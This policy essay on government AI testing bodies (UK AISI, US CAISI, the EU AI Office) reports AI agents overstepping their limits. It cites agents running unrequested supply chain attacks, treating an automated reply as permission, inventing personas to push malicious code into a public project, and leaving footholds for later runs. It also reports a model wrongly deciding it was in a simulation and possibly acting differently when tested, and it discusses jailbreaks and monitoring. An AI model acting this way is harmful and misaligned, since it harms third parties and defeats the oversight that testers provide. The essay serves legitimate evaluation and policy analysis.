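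AISI regards its figures as a minimum, because a larger budget, better tools or a human assistant could improve a model's performance. AISI had help with the test that few private evaluators could get. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, helped review the network's security design, and SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it.

### A disagreement about GPT-6 Astra

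OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. AISI had tested Astra before release, and in late September it published results that suggest the opposite.

AISI ran its test in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. It was looking for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the software they attacked was outside their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still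 completed some attacks.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because they measured different things. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its checks flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. AISI drew on earlier incidents to find situations where misbehavior was more likely. A model can behave better in everyday work but worse in a rare situation that resembles a past incident. AISI's figures also reflect both willingness and skill, because they count completed attacks and would miss a weaker model's failed attempts.

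AISI's main worry about its result was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. OpenAI has the same problem with its tests. On September 9, it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

This is the most useful case in AISI's record for the argument about independence. OpenAI's summary could mislead even if the company was honest. OpenAI was describing a new flagship, its average favored the model, and it had little commercial reason to look for a situation in which Astra did worse than its predecessor. AISI, which had no product to sell, found such a situation.

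### Research on persuasion and other neglected subjects

Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on persuasion and no papers from companies or universities on emotional attachment to chatbots. AISI has worked in both areas. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers found that training a model for political persuasion could make it up to 51 percent more persuasive but also made it systematically less accurate. That month, AISI also reported that nearly 10 percent of people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week.

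Surveys and persuasion experiments don't require a company's private data, so a public body can use them to fill some gaps in the published research, though not those that depend on companies' user logs.

A public body can also compare unreleased models from competing companies, which don't get to test each other's. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. Its staff had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, took several hours on later models, up from minutes on earlier ones. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reported that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling every eight months.

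AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. AISI says on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, a public body that blocked a closed model because of its hacking ability might gain only about half a year before an open model matched that ability.

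AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that companies, academics and other governments can run the same tests. This is a practical form of standards research, because people who dispute a result can repeat the test. AISI also makes grants to outside researchers, and in July 2025 it started the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers, so companies help fund some of the research that AISI commissions.

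### What the findings changed

AISI can influence a release only by persuading the developer. The best outcome is that AISI finds a flaw privately and the company fixes it before releasing the model. In at least one case, The Economist reported in February 2026, AISI found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. OpenAI also says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its voluntary work with the two governments strengthened its safeguards, including those against biological misuse.

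These accounts are encouraging, but they come largely from people with a stake in the arrangement's success. Companies want to show that they take outside advice, and AISI that its advice matters. Neither has to publish the weaknesses that AISI reported and the company chose not to fix.

A delayed release would be stronger evidence of AISI's influence. In the two best-documented cases of 2026, AISI announced its results after the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks before AISI published its findings on supply chain attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI announced that the model had beaten Zero Energy. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the released model had tighter safeguards.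 It is unclear whether AISI's work led OpenAI to tighten any of them. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but reportedly because of its own internal tests.

AISI's influence on the British government is easier to see. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organizations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also advised them to fix weaknesses within hours and disconnect old systems they could not protect, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. The NCSC admitted that little of this advice was new, but the test gave organizations a reason to act quickly.

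The institute also wrote to Burnham in late November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30 and promised to seek an agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. If a government relied on AI companies for this advice, it would have to take into account that they have a stake in the answer.

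### The accident in AISI's own tests

Testing by public institutions also carries risks. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and disclosed the incident in August.

The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

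In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer recognized the deception and rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places and later agents found and used them. The counts are therefore not reliable estimates of how often each model goes out of bounds.

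AISI accepted much of the blame. Some task instructions contained an error that led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody monitored the evaluation as it ran. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use to downloads. OpenAI noted that the instructions did name the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not.

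AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. The delay looks worse because the agents misbehaved from July 25 to 28, after OpenAI had said publicly on July 21 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

AISI had no product to launch or investors to please, so commercial pressure cannot explain its accident. The cause was closer to the inattention at OpenAI in May and June. A government that takes over dangerous testing also takes on this risk, and will need the same containment and live monitoring it would demand from a company.

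The accident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most of them only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other tests continued during the pause, including the pre-release work on GPT-6 Astra, but a country with only one public laboratory has no replacement when that laboratory has to stop.

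Like OpenAI, AISI investigated its own accident, and a government institute also has a reputation to protect. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. Meanwhile, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation in a simulation and studied how the model reasoned about the people it was targeting. Mythos 5 often concluded that these people were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

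This weakens a common defense of bad test results, which is that the model knew it was being tested. A model that reaches that conclusion on poor grounds may also reach it when it is dealing with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. The same reasoning makes AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra harder to dismiss.

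### How voluntary access works and fails

AISI gets to use unreleased models through voluntary agreements with their developers. The developers decide which models to share and when, and may switch off some safeguards for the institute. In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute was failing to test most leading models before release, despite promises companies had made around the Bletchley summit. Access then improved, and by February 2026 AISI had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

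This kind of cooperation made Britain look like a natural overseer. In *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, Olson (2026) argued in May that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. But the most important developers are American, so the US government can also block Britain's access to them.

The US government began to take more control in June. A presidential order asked companies to give US agencies up to 30 days to test new models before anyone outside government received them, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. That month, the government also temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

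Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model. He pointed out that AISI had recently tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

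Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The companies had just launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds the official's explanation that Washington wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models.

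It is reasonable to limit early access to a model that can find unknown flaws in software. Such a model is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired those flaws, and every additional organization with access is another place from which someone might steal it. But a British tester who has to wait may get the model only after its release, too late for any problems to be fixed beforehand. The wait also leaves British systems exposed for longer.

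Accounts differ on how far the block went. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarizes a Telegraph report that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials, and that this led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Politico instead described a request to let US agencies go first. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

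The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position by October 11, after private lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although he did not list them all. He also advised against taking this access for granted, because a country that depends on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether its access will last (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

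A British law could fix only part of this. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, which would give developers a reason to cooperate, but it could not make the US government let an unreleased model leave the country. If the two governments disagreed, British users might have to wait for the model or go without it.

Burnham has not yet proposed such a law. On November 30 he asked the companies to work with AISI on new international standards, and the institute is due to publish details before the next G20 meeting. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, which they can decline.

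## The US testing center and political control

The main argument for public safety bodies is that they are independent of AI companies. But they answer to politicians, who can dismiss their directors, cut their budgets and decide what they may publish. The American counterpart of AISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, has had three names under two presidents since 2023. Its record is the best available evidence of how far a public body can stay independent of its own government.

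### Founding and the first agreements

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and put it inside NIST. NIST has almost no regulatory powers, so companies have little reason to fear showing it their products. But Congress didn't establish the institute by law, so a later president could rename it or change its mission without a new law.

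In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like AISI's. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December, and published both sets of results. The American institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that many people consider the institute's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

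### A new mission in 2025

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the center these duties, among others:

- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
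- to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the latter;
- to help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The first duty resembles the institute's work under Biden, and the center stayed inside NIST. The last duty also makes the center an advocate for the industry whose products it tests. Its staff might have to report that an American model is dangerous while arguing abroad that rules for such models are excessive. A scientist could honestly hold both views, but foreign governments would have reason to discount the center's findings.

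The phrase "demonstrable risks" also gave priority to dangers that had already been observed. In mid-2025, that might have made research on AI agents escaping human control a very low priority. A year later, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the center. According to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior people at the White House had not known about the choice in advance.

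The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided to "move in a different direction". A spokesman confirmed that the department had chosen Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

In both versions, the department picked Burns and replaced him within days. They differ on whether he had started work, and only the unnamed sources say the White House made the decision and give a reason for it. Their explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defense secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote publicly that Burns had obviously lost the job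 because of his connection to Anthropic, though Ball did not claim to have been present when the decision was made.

Burns's recent employment at Anthropic was a reasonable argument against giving him the job, because he would have judged the models of his former colleagues and their competitors. An official with such a conflict usually sells his shares and stays out of decisions about his old employer, and Ball wrote that Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country. Christiano's years at OpenAI had not disqualified him. If the Post's sources are right, officials objected to Burns for a political reason, his former employer's feud with the government, rather than over a conflict of interest.

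Plans for public laboratories generally assume that good researchers will leave better-paid jobs at AI companies to work for the government. Researchers considering that move now have to ask whether the government will be on good terms with their former employer when they arrive.

### The agreements of May 2026

Fall had some early success. On May 5 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reported that the companies could supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Bowen and colleagues had wanted developers to test such versions and report on them. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the center had also renegotiated its agreements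 with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The center now had agreements with five leading developers.

The department removed the announcement from its website the same month, without explanation. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Removing the announcement would not by itself have canceled the agreements.

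### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order in early June. It gives the leading part in testing AI models for hacking ability to security agencies. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and a letter from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, describe how the process works:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities.
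2. They set a classified threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

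This is government testing against a government standard, two things that supporters of a transfer have asked for. But participation is voluntary, and outsiders cannot see the tests or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to the strongest models is commercially valuable.

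The federation proposes that research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the government, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. But they rely on Defense Department funding, so although they could catch technical errors, they might be less willing to contradict a political decision. Adding an assessor would also take up part of a short 30-day window.

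### The halt to published assessments

A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, again relied on unnamed sources. They said that the center was still testing models internally and that some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had given the center's existing work to a new group.

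A White House spokeswoman, speaking on the record, neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. On June 26, Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to ask that the center be free to publish its research "to the extent possible".

The center continued to publish on at least some Chinese models, although later accounts describe the halt as complete. In July it released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched on July 16. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI also published a 21-page report comparing GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, with earlier American and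 Chinese models.

In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had directed the center to study both and publish its findings as appropriate. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why publication had stopped, why Burns was removed and why the announcement was missing.

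Officials can have a good reason to keep some results on American models private. A detailed report on what an unreleased model can break into would help attackers as well as defenders. This matters less for Chinese models that anyone can download. But if the center publishes only the faults of foreign models, readers cannot tell whether American models are safer or whether the government prefers not to discuss their faults. The center could avoid much of this problem by publishing short summaries of its results on American models and keeping the dangerous details secret.

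### Mythos, Fable and the center's small part

The government took its most drastic action against an AI model in June, when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found something about Fable 5 that alarmed the White House. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same thing. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Journal, said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many of the cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

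The government had a center whose job was to settle technical disputes like this one, about a model's abilities. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence. Fall also reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer says it came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Wiles listened to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

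Personal relations also mattered, at least according to unnamed people quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A White House official blamed Anthropic's inability to communicate and said the government's "hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Both were defending their own side, and neither account includes a test result that would show whether the restriction was justified.

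Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not the center.

In the case of Mythos and Fable, officials were harsh on Anthropic, possibly on poor technical grounds. Critics of political control usually worry about the opposite, that officials will be too lenient with the industry. A test that the government had to publish and explain would have protected the public if the danger was real, and Anthropic if it was not.

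### Whether companies fixed what the center found

The evidence on the center's usefulness to developers is mixed. Brundage and colleagues, in their January paper on auditing, credited its tests with finding flaws that companies then fixed. In a 2025 account of its work with the American and British bodies, OpenAI said the center had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Together, the weaknesses could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the person on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

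By July 2026 the center's contribution was less visible. Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the center. Transformer concluded that AISI had been better at this work.

These accounts concern different models, so they can both be true. The missing credits are also weak evidence, because the center may have found nothing, tested too late for the card, or reported flaws that the company or the government kept private. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the center. The center found serious flaws in 2025, according to the company that fixed them. There is no comparable public evidence for 2026, and the halt on the center's reports makes it less likely to appear.

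### A new name and a new chain of command

On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the post had always been temporary, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall too, but he also wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. The administration has given no reason for the departure. The department promised a new director within weeks, but there was still none in early November.

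In the autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the field, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, and nobody has shown that one exists. NIST also had to retitle its general page on AI, which is now *Super intelligence* (2017). The change matters because a standards body needs terms with fixed meanings, and this one had to give up its most basic term because the president preferred another.

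Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and Wiles. None of them comes from the center or NIST.

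On October 12 CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site. An unnamed White House official had told the site that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job.

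The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* followed on November 8 with a similar account. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said people at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports appear to have different sources, which makes the basic claim fairly credible, but the government has not published an order changing who is in charge. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee because no document sets out who may give instructions to the center's scientists.

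### The battery additive affair of 1953

In the early 1950s, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, lost his job over a test result and later got it back. According to NIST's official history of the period, the Bureau, which was also part of the Commerce Department, tested AD-X2, a powder that a California company sold to make car batteries last longer, and found that it did no good. The manufacturer, Jess Ritchie, complained to Congress, and a Senate committee obtained tests from MIT that his supporters took as proof that the powder worked.

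In March 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks argued that the Bureau had not been objective because it ignored the market, where Ritchie had satisfied customers. Scientists protested across the country, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the Bureau's employees might leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay temporarily while the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, reviewed the Bureau's battery tests. He made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the Academy's committee reported that the Bureau's work was good and AD-X2 was worthless. Astin remained director until 1969.

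Astin had little legal protection. Congress had created the Bureau by statute in 1901, but the secretary could still push him out. The protests saved his job, partly because the dispute concerned a published result that any chemist could check by buying a battery and a packet of AD-X2. After he was reinstated, the Academy gave both sides a verdict from outside the department.

Burns had been in the job for four days at most and had no result to defend. A scientist defending the center's later work would also have a harder time than Astin's supporters did, because outsiders cannot repeat a test of an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, let alone one that uses a classified benchmark. Publication would give the center some of the protection that Astin had, so the halt hides results and also makes later interference easier.

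The comparison is also limited, because Weeks dismissed Astin over Bureau findings he disliked, and nobody has produced evidence that officials in 2026 changed one of the center's results or punished a scientist for reporting one. They reportedly did control who led the center and what it published, which is still serious.

### Politicization or influence

Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The second argument deserves more attention than it usually gets. The center was not close to the White House when the government restricted Mythos and Fable, and its tests apparently had little influence. If its senior scientists worked alongside the people making such decisions, they could at least object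 in time. Britain also moved AISI close to its prime minister, who then quoted the institute's warning to Parliament.

So far there is little support for the hopeful view. If The Information's source is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the center since about April. In the months that followed, it stopped publishing many of its results, had almost no effect on the biggest decision about an AI model and lost its second director of the year. Closer control may still bring the center influence, but it had not done so after half a year. Unlike the center, AISI kept publishing freely after its move, including results that embarrassed an important American company.

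A center can give the president private advice and still lack credibility with everyone else. Access matters most for warning the president quickly, but to give the public, foreign governments and rival companies a judgment they can trust, the center needs control over its own publications and a director whom officials cannot easily remove. Political control may also affect companies' cooperation, because they hand over models with the safeguards off under voluntary agreements, and a company in a dispute with the White House may hesitate to give that material to people who report to the White House.

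In June, OpenAI had argued for a stronger center, and in its blueprint it asked for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. These are good reasons, but OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because under its plan the center could only recommend changes, while security agencies might judge a model too risky and slow its release. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objected more broadly, warning that overzealous testing by any agency would hold back innovation.

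### National security and secrecy

Security agencies that take over testing bring skills that NIST lacks. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the center rather than replace it. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack computer networks, and some of that knowledge has to stay secret. Secret tests are also harder to cheat, because developers cannot train their models on the questions in advance.

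The main objection came from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group. He told the Associated Press that putting an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official in charge presents AI safety as a security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, so risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights get less attention. He also argued that the government should explain such consequential decisions in public and was not doing so.

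Executive Order 14409 supports Toh's point, because its classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model could pass every test in it and still give dangerous medical advice or discriminate against job applicants. Even within cybersecurity, secrecy hinders safety research, because outside scientists cannot find errors in a test they are not allowed to see. Researchers at AISI published the details of their accident and of the mistakes in their Zero Energy test, so other testers can learn from both.

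Much useful standards research needs no secrecy. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way. A better test would examine every step. Kapoor said there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. NIST could develop one in the open, much as the government's road safety agency publishes its crash test results.

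Security agencies could therefore keep the classified cyber tests while the center publishes methods, results on other risks, and summaries of the cyber results. Lutnick's 2025 mission for the center already assigned it the unclassified tests, but it has no right to publish them against the White House's wishes.

### What Congress could change

Two proposals in Congress would give the center a firmer legal footing. Transformer described them in July:

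| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Writes the center's existing role into law | Has the center license and oversee private auditors |
| Money authorized | $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | Inside NIST for now, with a study of whether to move it | Outside NIST but still in the Commerce Department |
| Duty on companies | Cooperation remains voluntary | Frontier developers must have a licensed auditor but need not follow its advice |
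| Position in July 2026 | House Science Committee had marked it up, the stage at which members amend a bill | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |

The $20 million is the most a House rule allowed the committee to authorize, and supporters of a larger sum had to drop their amendments. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. Even so, $20 million would be more than the center has this year, which is about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. A legal mandate and steadier funding might persuade more people to join the center.

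Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft Great American AI Act. Its provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats and nearly ended the bill's chances in this Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the bill separately, and the section on the center could return that way. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate technology companies. Those majorities may take more interest in the center, but they are unlikely to accept the override as written.

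Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the center to another department, such as Energy, Defense or State. They see a conflict between the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth and the center's duty to report dangers. The Energy Department has powerful computers and experience with secret research, so it could help with the most demanding tests. Moving the center there would reduce the conflict, but the center would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

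Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish, but Astin's case suggests it would not protect the center's director. As Transformer describes them, neither proposal gives the director a fixed term or requires the center to publish its findings. Courts might strike down a fixed term, because the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A duty to publish would be easier to defend. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of every test within a set period, with dangerous details in a classified annex, and could ask the National Academy of Sciences to review disputed results.

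## The European Union's AI Office and technical standards

AISI and the American center can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The AI Office, which is part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand information from a frontier developer, examine its model, order the model off the European market and fine the company, but so far it has only asked questions.

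The EU's AI Office gets its powers from the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. The Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. National authorities enforce most of the rules for particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, explains. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. The Act puts a model in that category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but the European Commission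 can change the threshold or add a model for other reasons, such as its number of users. The Act therefore leaves routine testing to the companies, and the Office checks whether they have done it properly.

### The powers in the text of the Act

Four articles in the Commission's online edition of the Act set out what it can do to a developer:

- Under Article 91 it can request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
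- Under Article 92 the Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, or through other technical means, "including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to do the work.
- Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
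- Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for refusing any of the AI Office's requests, so the word "request" is misleading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information, evaluations and requests for measures as steps designed to escalate in sequence. The Office will probably use them that way, but the Act does not always require that order. To investigate a systemic risk, the Office can begin an evaluation without showing that a company's answers fell short, and the clause on withdrawing a model does not mention an evaluation.

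Article 92 doesn't mention a model's weights, which are separate from its source code. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers them, but a company that wanted to refuse white-box access could dispute that. The Act also doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model, so the Office would usually be acting on a model already on the market.

Companies get more protection in the EU than Anthropic had when the US government restricted its models in June. The Commission must give reasons when it asks for access to a model. Before it imposes a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also offer to fix a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

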